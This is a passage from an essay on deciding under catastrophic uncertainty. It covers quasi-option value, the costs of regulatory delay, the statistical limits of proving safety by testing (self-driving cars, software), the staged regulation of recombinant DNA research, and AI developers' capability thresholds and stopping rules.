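The reviews of RHIC gave upper limits on the risk but did not settle what limit would be acceptable. Kent argued in 2004 that reviewers should convert such limits into expected deaths and compare them with the risks that regulators allow elsewhere. With 6.5 billion people alive, a two-in-a-billion chance per year of killing everyone is equivalent to 13 expected deaths a year. No laboratory would get permission for an experiment that was certain to kill 13 bystanders every year. The true risk may be zero, but the limit alone does not rule those deaths out.

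Counting future people makes the standard impossibly strict. In *Don't Worry*, Sandberg considers ignoring any risk below one in ten billion, which means less than one expected death among people now alive. But if a catastrophe would also prevent 10^46 future lives, the threshold would have to be about 10^-46. Even Mangano's 10^-40 would then mean a million expected deaths. Nobody could show that an experiment met the 10^-46 threshold, because any argument is more likely than that to contain a mistake.

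This raises the worry that the method would forbid everything, since nobody can completely prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that, with no plausible mechanism either way, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel out. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* makes a similar point about a lottery. Someone may be wrong about how the lottery works, and the draw may even be fixed, but there is no more reason to think it is fixed for one ticket holder, Bob, than for any other, so his chance of winning stays tiny. Strangelets are different because physicists have described how a collider might make one, and nobody has described a similar danger from leaving the collider switched off.

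In *Unknown unknowns*, Crease (2016) rejects the case against colliders altogether. He separates established probabilities, such as those for coin tosses and human mortality, from subjective ones, which people derive from assumptions they cannot check, and he thinks it would be folly to act on subjective ones. He is right that "you never know" is no reason to close a laboratory, since the same objection would apply equally to vaccines and mobile phones. But a figure of 10^-40 for a disaster that has never happened is also a subjective probability, so by his own reasoning it should not reassure anyone either. The case for the colliders is better without that figure, because we can observe that old stars have survived without calculating any odds.

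The worry about forbidding everything applies only to tiny probabilities. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers this worry as an objection to taking catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence seriously, and answers that the probabilities people claim for those risks are very far from tiny.

For tiny risks, Sandberg suggests working backwards. Researchers can start from a destroyed world, ask what would have to happen just before it, and check whether those conditions can arise, rather than investigate every strange proposal in turn. LA-602 took a similar approach to whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Its argument that fusion must supply energy faster than radiation removes it applies to any bomb design, including those not yet invented.

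## What waiting to learn is worth

Checking a safety claim takes time, and people go without the technology's benefits while they wait. A delay can be worth more than the benefits lost if people learn something from it and can still change their plans. Economists have worked out how to value this chance to learn before deciding.

### Quasi-option value

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Arrow and Fisher considered whether to develop a wild area when the development would be irreversible and nobody yet knew how much the area was worth in its natural state. They showed that a decision-maker who ignores the chance of learning more will undervalue leaving the area alone. The French economist Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

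Economists call the missing amount *quasi-option value*. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. In an example with invented numbers, a government can dam a valley now or decide in ten years. The valley is equally likely to be ordinary or to contain something precious, such as a rare species.

| Option | First ten years | Later, if ordinary | Later, if precious | Average total |
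|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dam now | 5 | 25 | 25 | 30 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then dam | 0 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Wait, learn which it is, then choose | 0 | 25 | 40 | 32.5 |

The government should build the dam now if it expects to learn nothing, but wait if biologists will find out within ten years what the valley contains. It can then build if the valley is ordinary and preserve it if it is precious. The quasi-option value is the amount that learning adds to the value of waiting, which is 32.5 − 25 = 7.5. Waiting also gives up 5 in benefits, so the government gains only 2.5 overall.

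Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, explains that economists use similar names for both figures. Quasi-option value is the value of learning if the valley is preserved, while the option value in Dixit and Pindyck's work on investment is the net value of preserving it. Someone who used 7.5 as the net gain would be leaving out the cost of waiting.

The case for waiting also depends on irreversibility. If the government could remove the dam at no cost and restore the valley completely, it should build now, collect the 5, and remove the dam later if the valley turned out to be precious. It would still benefit from the biologists' work but would have no reason to wait for it. This argument doesn't assume that the government dislikes risk, since the table compares simple averages.

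### When the prospect of learning favours caution

The dam is an all-or-nothing choice, but people can often choose how much of something to do, such as how much carbon dioxide to emit. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some conclusions about option value need to change when people can choose from a range of development levels.

*Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1980) gives a more general condition. Let *x* be the amount of an activity today, let *p* be people's beliefs when they make their next decision, and let J(x, p) be the best result they can then expect. The slope of J with respect to *x* measures how a little more activity today would change that result. People who expect better information should do less today if this slope is a concave function of *p*, and more if it is convex.

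A function is concave if its graph bends downwards, so that the average of its values at two points is no higher than its value halfway between them. Better information spreads beliefs out. For example, a belief of 50 percent might become 0 or 100 percent. This lowers the average of a concave function, so more activity today looks worse.

In the dam example, if the government will still think in ten years that the valley has a 50 percent chance of being precious, building now doesn't reduce its later benefits, because it would build then anyway. If it will know for certain by then whether the valley is precious, building now loses nothing if the valley is ordinary and 15 (40 − 25) if it is precious. The average loss is 7.5, equal to the quasi-option value.

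Epstein's condition is hard to apply without knowing the shape of J. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, worked out what the condition implies for substances whose harm builds up with use, such as carbon dioxide and asbestos. In their model, people use a substance in two periods, and scientists learn more about how harmful it is between the two. The damage depends on how much people use in the second period plus whatever remains from the first.

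This prospect pulls in opposite directions. People will be able to adjust their later use to what scientists discover, so they can expect to be better off and have less reason to hold back now. But their later use will also be less predictable, because it depends on the discovery, and people often respond to an uncertain future by holding more in reserve. The balance depends on their utility function *v*, which gives the value they place on each level of consumption, and in particular on two measures:

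- *Absolute risk aversion*, A = −v″/v′, measures how much people dislike a gamble.
- *Absolute prudence*, P = −v‴/v″, measures how much they save when their future becomes more uncertain.

Gollier and colleagues proved that P must be at least twice A for better information to always call for less use today. This condition is also sufficient for several standard kinds of preferences and risks.

Economists often assume *constant relative risk aversion*, which means that rich and poor people have the same attitude to gambling a given percentage of their consumption. If γ measures this aversion and *c* is consumption, then A = γ/c and P = (γ + 1)/c, so P is at least 2A when γ ≤ 1. When γ = 1, the prospect of learning makes no difference.

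This condition is hard to meet. Someone with a γ of 1 is indifferent to a bet with equal chances of doubling and halving their consumption, so the prospect of learning favours caution only for people who would want to take that bet. Gollier and colleagues report that estimates of γ range from 0.1 to 100. In their simulations, new evidence moved the chance of severe damage from 50 percent to as much as 70 percent or as little as 30 percent. With a γ of 0.5, the prospect of this evidence cut use in the first period from 10 to 4, or to less than 2 if nobody could remove the substance afterwards. With a γ of 2, the prospect of evidence increased first-period use if people could remove the substance.

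Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, object that the condition is sufficient but not necessary, so learning can still favour caution when the condition fails. Much of this disagreement arises because the condition is necessary to guarantee that learning favours caution for every possible improvement in information, but may not be necessary in a particular case. In one simulation by Gollier and colleagues, with a γ of 2 and a substance nobody could remove, slightly better information reduced use of the substance when people expected to learn little and increased it when they expected to learn more.

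Gollier and Treich conclude that the rule "more uncertainty, keep more flexibility" has a weak economic basis, because effects like these can outweigh the value of flexibility. That is a good reason to doubt the rule as a general guide for pollution. Their objection matters less for the first firing at Project Inner Space, which was a single all-or-nothing choice, than it would for a programme of many bore holes if each one weakened the crust a little further.

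### A survey that can miss the danger

The earlier payoff table assumed that a survey of the crust would always be right. Suppose instead that there is a 1 percent chance that the crust is weak, and that the survey detects a weak crust with probability *s* but never raises a false alarm. Without a survey, firing is worth slightly less than abandoning the project:

0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 10,000 = −1

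If the commissioners test first and fire after a clean result, there are three possible outcomes. When the survey misses a weak crust, they lose 10,000 in the disaster plus the 20 they have already spent on the survey and the delay. With an *s* of 0.9, the average is about 69:

- Sound crust: 0.99 × 80 = 79.2
- Weak crust, detected: 0.01 × 0.9 × (−10) = −0.09
- Weak crust, missed: 0.01 × 0.1 × (−10,020) = −10.02

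For any value of *s*, the average is 79.2 − 0.1s − 100.2(1 − s), or 100.1s − 21. It is above zero only if *s* is more than about 0.21, so a survey that finds fewer than about one in five weak crusts is worse than giving up.

Delay has value only if it brings information that could change the decision. If the commissioners waited for the same length of time and then fired without a survey, the average would fall from −1 to −11. If *s* is below about 0.11, even a clean result leaves so much danger that the commissioners should still abandon the project, so the survey couldn't affect their decision. Between 0.11 and 0.21, the survey could change their decision, but not often enough to be worth doing. Even a perfect survey isn't worth doing if a weak crust is unlikely enough, as the earlier table shows.

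False alarms do surprisingly little damage in this example. Suppose the survey still detects 90 percent of weak crusts but also wrongly flags half of all sound ones as weak. Each false alarm lowers the commissioners' payoff by 90, from 80 to −10. The average payoff falls by 0.99 × 0.5 × 90, or about 45, but is still about 25. Missing a weak crust lowers the payoff by more than 10,000, so it makes sense to accept many false alarms to avoid one miss.

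The survey's main weakness is that it tests only for known dangers. Suppose half of the 1 percent comes from fissures, which the survey detects 90 percent of the time, and half comes from dangers like the hydrogen, which it never detects. Then *s* is only 0.45 and testing is worth about 24, which still makes it the best option. After a clean result, the chance of disaster would still be about 0.55 percent, but a commissioner who thought the survey detected 90 percent of all dangers would put it at 0.1 percent.

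### Irreversible harm and irreversible delay

Sunstein turned quasi-option value into a legal principle in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). His Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle applies when regulators face a possible irreversible loss and are uncertain how likely or how large it is. They should then be willing to pay up to the option value to keep their options open until they know more. This limit makes the principle more moderate than a ban on anything that might cause irreversible harm, and it gives regulators a reason to end a restriction when they no longer expect to learn from it.

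Delay can be irreversible too, as Sunstein recognises. If someone dies for lack of a medicine, approving it a year later does not help them. Money spent on precautions may also be impossible to recover. Gollier and colleagues quote the economist Charles Kolstad, who observes that a society cannot instantly get rid of its pollution-control equipment if it learns that the pollution does little damage. In Kolstad's model, this kind of irreversibility makes precaution a mistake.

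Waiting can also mean missing an opportunity. In the late 1970s, the outer planets were in positions that allowed one spacecraft to visit all four, which happens about once every 176 years. If NASA had waited a decade for better cameras, it could not have sent Voyager 2 past all four.

Calling a loss irreversible therefore doesn't show which option to choose. A death during a delay counts fully against waiting, whether or not anyone learns anything. Quasi-option value is an additional consideration that depends on whether new information would make people want to reverse their choice. Narain and colleagues define the irreversibility effect as better information moving the first choice closer to the option that leaves the most freedom later. For Project Inner Space, that option was waiting, since the commissioners could still fire after a survey but could not undo a crack after firing.

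They could also have accepted a much larger loss from delay. With an *s* of 0.9, the loss would have to be about 80, instead of 10, before testing became no better than abandoning the project. Even if waiting destroyed three-quarters of the benefit of a successful firing, a good survey would still be worth having. The objection to delay is much stronger where the possible harm is smaller, or where people are already dying of something the technology could prevent.

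### The cost of slow drug approval

Medicines provide some of the best evidence on how much is lost through delay. In 1992, the US Congress allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to charge companies fees, which paid for more reviewers, and the agency agreed to meet deadlines for its reviews. *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimated the value of the faster approvals that followed.

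They estimated how much sooner drugs reached the market because of the law, then used sales data to work out what patients and companies gained from the extra time. The gains totaled $14 billion to $31 billion. They converted this to 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, which implies a value of $100,000 per year. To estimate the harm, they looked at drugs that companies submitted under the new system and later withdrew for safety reasons. Their extreme upper limit for the loss was about 56,000 years of life. Even the lowest estimate of the benefit was two and a half times that.

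Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, reported that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely than others to be withdrawn later or to need serious new warnings, which suggests that the deadlines made reviews less safe. FDA officials disputed the data. If the finding is right, the upper limit of 56,000 may be too low, because it leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on the market. The estimate of the benefit is also indirect because it is based on sales. What patients and their insurers paid for a drug can be very different from how much it improved anyone's health.

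The study is more convincing about review delays, because the law mainly shortened the time the FDA took to review evidence that companies had already collected. Waiting for a free reviewer produces no new information about the drug, so that part of the delay only does harm, as it did when the commissioners waited without a survey. The study doesn't show that regulators should shorten trials, which are how people learn whether a drug is safe.

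A different FDA delay was very valuable. In 1960, the reviewer Frances Kelsey refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe, and kept asking its American distributor for better evidence of safety. Late in 1961, while she was still holding out, doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects. Americans learned by waiting, but only because people elsewhere had taken the drug and been harmed. A country cannot learn this way about a technology that could harm the whole world the first time anyone uses it.

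### What Sorenson lost by waiting

A few months of surveying would have delayed the public's energy from magma by a few months, but Sorenson might not have lived to see the project succeed. Suppose he had a one in five chance of surviving until the survey was finished, and the crust had a 1 percent chance of being weak. He had about a 99 percent chance of seeing the project succeed if he fired at once, and about a 20 percent chance if he waited, however good the survey was. So he should have fired at once if he cared only about living to see it succeed.

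His illness also gave him less reason to worry about harm that would take years to appear. He had only a few months to live, so he would not have been there if the drilling had caused a disaster a decade later. The people around the Indian Ocean would have had to live with any damage to the crust for the rest of their lives.

A mismatch like this can arise without a terminal illness, since an elected official may leave office before the results of a decision arrive. *Optimists, Pessimists, and the Precautionary Principle* models people who differ in how optimistic they are and make decisions in two periods. In the model, an elected decision-maker takes precautions less often than would be best for society. Precaution is more common when the same person decides in both periods, and when research is better at reducing uncertainty. Sorenson, who decided to fire, was unlikely to be around for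 later decisions.

Sorenson had too much reason to hurry, but the opposite mismatch can make officials too cautious. A drug regulator who approves a dangerous medicine may face a public inquiry, while patients who die waiting for a good one are hard to identify and seldom blame the regulator.

Sorenson's illness was a reason for him to want an early firing, but not for the people he endangered to accept one. Even without knowing his diagnosis, the commissioners could have asked him what the public would lose during a three-month survey, and let someone with no personal deadline decide whether to fire. They could also have promised that the project would carry his name whenever it succeeded, which might have made waiting easier for him with almost no downside for anyone else.

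## What monitoring can and cannot show

A survey would have let the commissioners learn about the crust before the firing. But some dangers appear only when people use a technology, so waiting will not reveal them. *Learning by doing* means finding out about a technology by using it or expanding its use. It has worked well for many technologies, but it depends on early trials revealing dangers while people can still act on the warning.

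### The case for trial and error

The best-known argument for going ahead is in the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky's *Searching for Safety* (1988). The essay *Carrying the Fire* quotes his opening distinction between "trial and error, and trial without error". Trial and error means trying something, seeing what goes wrong and correcting it, whereas trial without error means nobody may start until they can show that nothing will go wrong. Wildavsky thought that what he called *resilience* (recovering from harm and learning from it) was usually better than *anticipation* (predicting and preventing dangers).

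Wildavsky argued that people can only anticipate dangers they have thought of. If they spend their money on those, they may have little left for the dangers that arise, whereas wealth and general know-how help against almost anything. CEI's *Risks in the Modern World*, an essay from an American think tank that opposes much regulation, summarises this as "wealthier is healthier". A safety rule that makes people poorer can therefore cause deaths, and Wildavsky wanted every such rule to save more people than it killed. He also argued that fewer trials mean fewer mistakes to learn from, so more errors stay uncorrected.

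Engineers tested the cabin of the first jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, and expected it to last for years, but in 1954 two Comets broke up in the air, killing 56 people. Investigators put another Comet in a tank of water and raised and lowered the pressure until the cabin split from metal fatigue. Nobody had foreseen the problem well enough to look for it properly beforehand, but engineers used what they learned to build safer aircraft.

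Wildavsky did not apply this to every danger. Ten years before the book, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) accepted in *The Prophylactic Presidency* that if the slightest error could spread through a whole system and cause a catastrophe, people would have to anticipate the difficulties they could not recover from. Just after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Wildavsky (1979) denied in a letter, *Trial Without Error*, that the accident refuted his claim that "No Risk is the Highest Risk of All". But the accident was a poor test of that claim, because the plant's neighbours survived and the industry could learn from it.

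Bostrom's *The unfinished fable of the sparrows* contains another argument for going ahead, although he meant it as a warning about machines more intelligent than people. A flock of sparrows decides to find an owl's egg and raise the chick as a helper. One sparrow wants to learn how to tame owls first, but the elder replies that taming sounds very difficult and finding an egg will be hard enough, so they should start with the egg. While the rest of the flock searches, the few sparrows who stay behind to study taming find it very difficult, "especially in the absence of an actual owl to practice on".

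Pastus's plan is reckless, but the sparrows who stay behind have no theory of owls, so they may learn very little until they have an owl. Researchers can sometimes get far without the thing they are studying. In 1994, Peter Shor published a method for factoring large numbers on a quantum computer, before anyone had built one that could run it. He could do this because physicists already had a good theory of how such a machine would behave.

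### Four conditions

The sparrows could try a compromise. They could hatch an owlet, practise on it, and kill it before it is big enough to eat them. This would be a reasonable plan if four conditions held:

- *Early harm is small and visible.* The owlet gives some sign of danger that the sparrows notice, such as snapping at them, while it is still too weak to kill.
- *Early harm resembles later harm.* What the sparrows learn from the owlet is also true of the adult. An owlet that sits quietly because it cannot yet fly tells them little.
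- *The harm appears before the point of no return.* The sparrows need enough time to recognise the sign and act on it.
- *Someone can and will stop.* The sparrows are still strong enough to kill the owlet, and are willing to do so even if it has started helping with the nests.

The case for proceeding and monitoring depends on all four conditions. If the harm is visible early enough to act on but nobody has the authority to stop the technology, monitoring can document the disaster but not prevent it.

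Project Inner Space met none of these conditions. Sorenson's only trial was at full scale, so there was no early stage in which harm could be small. The years of underground nuclear tests could have served as that stage. If Rampion was right, they had already left fissures in the crust, but nobody had surveyed for them.

A series of smaller charges, with instruments to record the tremors, would have been much better because it might have shown whether the fissures were spreading. The hydrogen would have been harder to detect, because charges too small or too shallow to ignite it would have gone off normally, and the first one that did ignite it might have set off the whole reservoir. Small trials are a poor guide to harm that begins suddenly at some unknown point, though they work well when harm grows gradually with scale.

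The decision became irreversible when Sorenson fired the missile. The first visible result was a flow of magma, which everyone took for success, and the earthquakes came after the crack had opened. Sir Charles tried to stop the firing, but all he could do was telephone Sorenson, who wanted it most.

Mirror bacteria would meet the same conditions poorly, because the escape of a few cells might start an irreversible spread. Aircraft meet them much better. A crash is terrible for the people on board, but everyone notices it, and regulators can ground the other planes the same day.

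### How much a clean record proves

If the early trials go well, the next question is how much safety they have demonstrated. In the ruin argument, (1 − p)^n was the chance of getting through *n* independent trials safely. Statisticians use the same formula to ask how high *p*, the chance of failure in each trial, could be before a clean record became surprising, meaning less than 5 percent likely:

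(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so *p* is about 3/n, a result called the *rule of three*. After 300 trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1 percent, and after 3,000 it is about 0.1 percent. The approximation is inaccurate for very few trials. After one success, the exact limit is 95 percent, so even a perfect first firing at Project Inner Space would have shown almost nothing about the next.

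*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains that 95 percent confidence means that if the failure rate were above the limit, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5 percent. It does not mean there is a 95 percent chance that the rate is below the limit. To calculate that chance, an assessor must use Bayesian inference, which starts with a probability for each possible failure rate and updates it with the test results.

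Under this rule, people would have to use a technology three million times without a disaster to show by trials alone that its chance of disaster is less than one in a million per use. If the true chance were exactly one in a million, that many uses would cause three disasters on average. Societies can accept this when the harm is minor, such as a dented car, but not when it is ruinous.

### Automated cars

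*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 percent confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, developers would have to drive them about 275 million miles (3 ÷ 0.0000000109) without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so roughly 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show the same for injuries.

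The 275 million miles is a minimum because it assumes that nobody dies. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million. A car exactly as safe as the average human driver would have only a 5 percent chance of covering 275 million miles without a death, and a car ten times as safe would still have at least one death over that distance about a quarter of the time. Estimating the death rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove the cars safe by test-driving them before putting them on sale. Google's cars had covered only about 1.3 million miles by then.

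Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, has since reported 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in five American urban areas. Compared with human drivers in the same areas, it reports 82 percent fewer crashes that caused any injury and 95 percent fewer that caused a serious injury or death. The second figure means about 3 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58.

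These are the company's own figures, but outside researchers can check them against crash reports that federal rules require, and journals have reviewed the methods. Waymo acknowledges that it does not yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths alone. Waymo's total is now close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but passing that number would not be conclusive, because their benchmark covers every kind of American road, while Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways and its cities get hardly any snow. Analysts make a similar complaint, noting that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). Waymo also combines miles from many versions of its software, so the total does not describe any single version.

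The fall in serious injuries is still good evidence that the cars cause fewer deaths in ordinary traffic, because many fatal crashes are more violent versions of crashes that people survive. It is much weaker evidence about other kinds of danger, such as the cyberattacks that Kalra and Paddock mention. An attack could make thousands of cars fail on the same afternoon, and millions of miles without an attack show little about what would happen during one.

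Waymo collected most of this evidence by carrying passengers, so it had to deploy the cars before it had the proof. This was defensible because the cars came fairly close to meeting the four conditions. Crashes are local and visible, minor ones are far more common than fatal ones, and the company or its regulators can take the cars off the road. Waymo also cites a RAND model in which deploying cars that are only slightly safer than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. The model is a good reason not to demand perfection, but it assumes the cars are already safer than human drivers, and that still requires evidence.

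### Software that has never failed

Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, complains that Kalra and Paddock overlooked computer scientists who had reached the same conclusion about aircraft decades earlier. Civil aircraft are commonly required to have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, point out that with a system that only just met this strict requirement, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

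They asked what an observer who starts with no opinion about a program could conclude from watching it run without failing. If it has run for a time t₀, the chance that it will run for a further time *t* is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance of getting through another 1,000, a 10 percent chance of another 9,000, and about a 0.1 percent chance of a million. An observer would have to watch for a billion hours without a failure, or about 114,000 years, before there was an even chance of a billion more. Watching a thousand copies at once would still take 114 years.

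Finding and repairing faults improves reliability less and less as testing continues. In one military-style command and control system, testers had to run the program nearly 12 times as long to make it less than four times as reliable. Faults that often cause trouble appear early and get repaired, so the faults that remain rarely cause trouble. Littlewood and Strigini mention data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one.

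Engineers can load a bridge with far more weight than it will normally carry, and if it holds, ordinary traffic is probably safe. This kind of test works less well for software, because a program can handle millions of difficult inputs correctly and then fail on an unremarkable combination that nobody tried. A program that works in one environment may also fail in another.

Other evidence, such as a developer's record on earlier products, can add confidence. But if a method has produced 10 sufficiently reliable programs out of 10, an observer with no prior opinion should give the next one only an 11/12 chance, or about 92 percent, of being reliable enough. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that very high reliability is possible in complex software but that nobody could demonstrate it in advance. Some products, including American telephone exchanges, proved extremely reliable, but people learned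 this only after using many copies.

### Expanding in steps

Regulators could respond by asking companies to show less. A company may be unable to show that its cars will cause fewer than one death per 100 million miles, but it might show that a small fleet will probably get through the next year without an accident. If the fleet does, the company will have better evidence for a larger one. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) worked out how quickly a fleet can grow on this basis. Their *confidence horizon* is the amount of future use that stays within an agreed level of risk.

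Suppose, using invented numbers, that assessors are 90 percent sure a car's software will never cause an accident, but have no idea how often it would cause one if they are wrong. The car then drives a million miles without an accident. To be cautious, the assessors assume whichever accident rate makes a future accident most likely given that record. This rate lies between the extremes, because a very high rate would almost certainly have caused an accident already and a very low one would add little risk. Under this assumption, the chance of an accident in the next three million miles is at most about 5 percent. If those miles also go well, the car has a record of four million miles and can drive another 12 million at the same level of risk.

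The assessors' starting confidence matters a great deal. If they were only 50 percent sure, a million miles without an accident would justify about 200,000 more at a 5 percent risk of an accident. An observer who started with no opinion, as in Littlewood and Strigini's formula, could allow only about 53,000 more. For the test for deaths, Bishop and colleagues report that 69 million miles could replace the 275 million if assessors were already 90 percent sure that the cars were a hundred times safer than the target.

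That confidence has to come from evidence other than road driving, such as the car's design and tests in simulation, and it may be misplaced. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) uses the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples of how badly an advance assessment can fail. Strigini (2025) accounts for the chance that an analysis is mistaken in the same way as Ord and colleagues. In his example, a calculated risk of one in ten million per mission rises to about one in a thousand if there is a 10 percent chance that the true risk is one in a hundred.

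He suggests preparing a backup claim, based on separate facts, that would still hold if the main analysis failed. If the backup limited the risk to one in 10,000, the overall figure would fall to about one in 100,000. Safe operation without surprises can then reduce the remaining doubt.

Bishop and colleagues' method also assumes that every mile or trip has the same chance of an accident, independently of the others. This is a tolerable approximation for a shuttle on one route, but less so for a fleet that moves into new cities or receives new software. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes ways to carry evidence over from an old version, but some of these assume that the new version is an improvement. A larger fleet also reaches its confidence horizon sooner, so a company that doubles its number of cars has half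 as long before it needs to review the evidence again.

### Counting only what you expect

All these calculations depend on observers noticing a failure when it happens. Michael Crichton's novel *Jurassic Park* (1990) illustrates how they might not. The staff of an island park have made all their genetically engineered dinosaurs female so that they cannot breed. Sensors and cameras cover most of the island, and a computer regularly counts the animals. It finds 238, the number the staff expect.

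In Michael Crichton's novel *Jurassic Park*, the park's computer counts 238 dinosaurs, the expected number. When the mathematician Ian Malcolm asks the staff to make it search for more, it finds 292, including 37 velociraptors where there should be 8. The staff had worried only about losing animals, so the program stopped counting once it reached the expected total and could not detect extra ones. The count would have been 238 whether or not the animals were breeding, so it was not evidence that they weren't.

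The staff also had a graph of the heights of one small species. They had released these animals in three batches, so the heights should have formed three separate peaks. Instead, the graph showed one smooth peak, as in a population with animals of every age. Malcolm was checking whether the park worked as its designers claimed, so he realized the animals were breeding. The staff missed this because they were checking that nothing had escaped.

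Doctors once made a mistake similar to the one in the novel. In the 1980s, they gave many heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, which are a sign of a higher risk of death. The drugs did suppress them, so doctors who monitored only heartbeats would have thought the treatment was working. But when a large trial in the United States compared two of these drugs with a placebo and counted deaths, more than twice as many patients died on the drugs.

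Counting deaths from every cause is useful because nobody has to guess in advance how a drug might kill. Monitors of other technologies could likewise look at broad totals, investigate results that seem too good, and ask someone with no stake in the project what would show that it was going wrong. They will still miss harms that do not affect anything they measure.

### Recombinant DNA

Biologists combined precaution and monitoring quite successfully in the 1970s. They had learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg at Stanford planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and he postponed the work.

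In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to bacterial DNA. Nobody had observed any harm. The following February, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed on how to replace the moratorium. Researchers could do low-risk experiments with ordinary precautions. Riskier ones required more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside them, and scientists were not to do the most dangerous ones. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these recommendations into detailed rules for the research it funded.

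Scientists then tested some of the fears directly. Malcolm Martin, Wallace Rowe and their colleagues put DNA from polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily, into *E. coli* and exposed mice to the bacteria. The viral DNA was far less infectious in this form than in the virus itself. Other researchers found that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. The NIH began relaxing its rules in 1979 and relaxed them further in the early 1980s. In 1982, American regulators approved human insulin made by engineered bacteria.

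This staged release nearly met the four conditions. Experiments began on a small scale, weakened bacteria made an escape less likely to matter, and the NIH could withhold money from anyone who broke the rules. The hardest condition to meet was that early harm should resemble later harm, since a few years without visible harm could not rule out cancers that take decades to develop. The mouse experiment was valuable because it used a virus whose effects would show up within weeks, so the researchers learned much more from it than from the absence of accidents.

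James Watson, who signed the 1974 letter, later called the moratorium a mistake. The fears do seem exaggerated now, but the signers did not have the results of later experiments. The precautions delayed some research by months and made other work slower and more expensive for several years. That was a modest burden for learning whether the fears were justified, and the restrictions were lifted as the evidence improved.

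### Thresholds for advanced AI

Some AI developers have borrowed from this approach. In 2023, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a Responsible Scaling Policy with levels of protection loosely modelled on those for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. The policy relied on *capability thresholds*, abilities that would make a model much more dangerous, such as being able to give someone with basic scientific training substantial help in making a biological weapon. Anthropic would test its models for these abilities and pause if a model reached a threshold before the matching safeguards were ready. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published frameworks with their own thresholds.

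A threshold combined with a promise to pause is a *stopping rule*, a condition set in advance for halting an activity. Setting it in advance is useful because people who have spent years and billions of dollars on a project can usually find a reason to continue. Testing for abilities also lets developers act before anyone gets hurt. This can help them stop before the point of no return, as long as the ability appears in tests before anyone can misuse it.

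The tests have the usual weaknesses of monitoring. Testers can look only for abilities they have thought of, and users may later get more out of a model than the testers did. The results can also be unclear. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold for help with weapons, so it applied the stricter safeguards without establishing that they were necessary. This precaution was reasonable, because leaving out a safeguard that was needed would do far more harm than adding one that wasn't.

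Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's main reason was that if one careful developer paused, developers with weaker protections would continue and set the pace, which could make the world less safe. It also argued that unclear test results made it hard to persuade others to act, and that governments had been slow to act. It promised instead to publish safety plans and regular risk reports.

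The argument about competitors is serious. If others will soon build an equally dangerous model, a pause by one company removes little of the danger and may lose that company the chance to influence how the others build theirs. But any developer without a clear lead can make the same argument. If they all do, none of them will stop in a close race, which is when they are most likely to cut corners. The change also weakens the case for letting developers proceed, because reports on risk can help people see a danger coming but do not commit anyone to stop when it comes.

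Biologists could pause recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 more easily than AI developers could pause their work now. Relatively few laboratories could do the experiments, many of them depended on public grants, and a scientist who waited a year lost little more than the chance to publish first. AI developers compete for customers and investors, and they have no common funder who could make them all wait.

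## Why warnings arrive too late

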